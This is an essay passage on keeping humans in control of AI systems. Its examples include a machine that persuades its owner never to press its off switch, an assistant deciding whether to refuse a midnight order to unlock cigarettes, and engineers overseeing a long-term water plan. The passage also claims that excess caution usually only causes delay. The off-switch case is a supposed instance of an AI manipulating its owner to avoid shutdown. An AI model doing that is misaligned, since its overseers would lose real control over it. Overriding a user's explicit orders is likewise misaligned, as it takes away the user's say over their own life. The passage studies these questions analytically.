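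Other cases are harder. For example, a machine could leave its off switch alone but persuade its owner never to press it. She is still in control if it persuaded her with accurate information, but not if it frightened or flattered her. To tell the difference, the machine has to learn what counts as manipulation, which depends partly on the kinds of influence she would accept if she understood them.

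Or suppose the woman who wants to quit smoking asks her assistant to lock up her cigarettes until morning, then orders it at midnight to unlock them. Obeying gives her more options, but refusing may give her more control over her life. The assistant has to decide which of her choices to treat as authoritative, and it can't do that by counting the futures open to her. It needs a normative assumption, the same one an IRL program would need to learn whether she values smoking. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's agency, includes a milder case. It gives high scores to an assistant that guides a student through a problem without revealing the answer, because she has asked to work it out herself, though another student might only want to finish.

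A rough grasp of these things might be enough for a machine. Rohin Shah has suggested that it could learn some of what people ultimately want, such as that they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering, without being able to turn this into a function to maximise. It would need to understand enough to notice when a plan might threaten someone's control, and it could then stop and ask. This requires much less than learning broad values, because the machine doesn't need to work out how a person would trade off every pair of things they care about, and being too cautious usually only causes delay. Pretrained models have also been trained on a lot of text about manipulation and consent, so they don't have to learn these concepts from demonstrations.

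This hope seems reasonable as long as people understand their own answer. The engineers in charge of the water supply can keep the power to cancel the plan at any time, but they won't know when to use it if they can't tell whether closing the reservoir is a mistake. To warn them at the right moment, the machine would have to predict which consequences they would object to if they understood them, and those consequences would play out over thirty years in circumstances nobody has yet faced.
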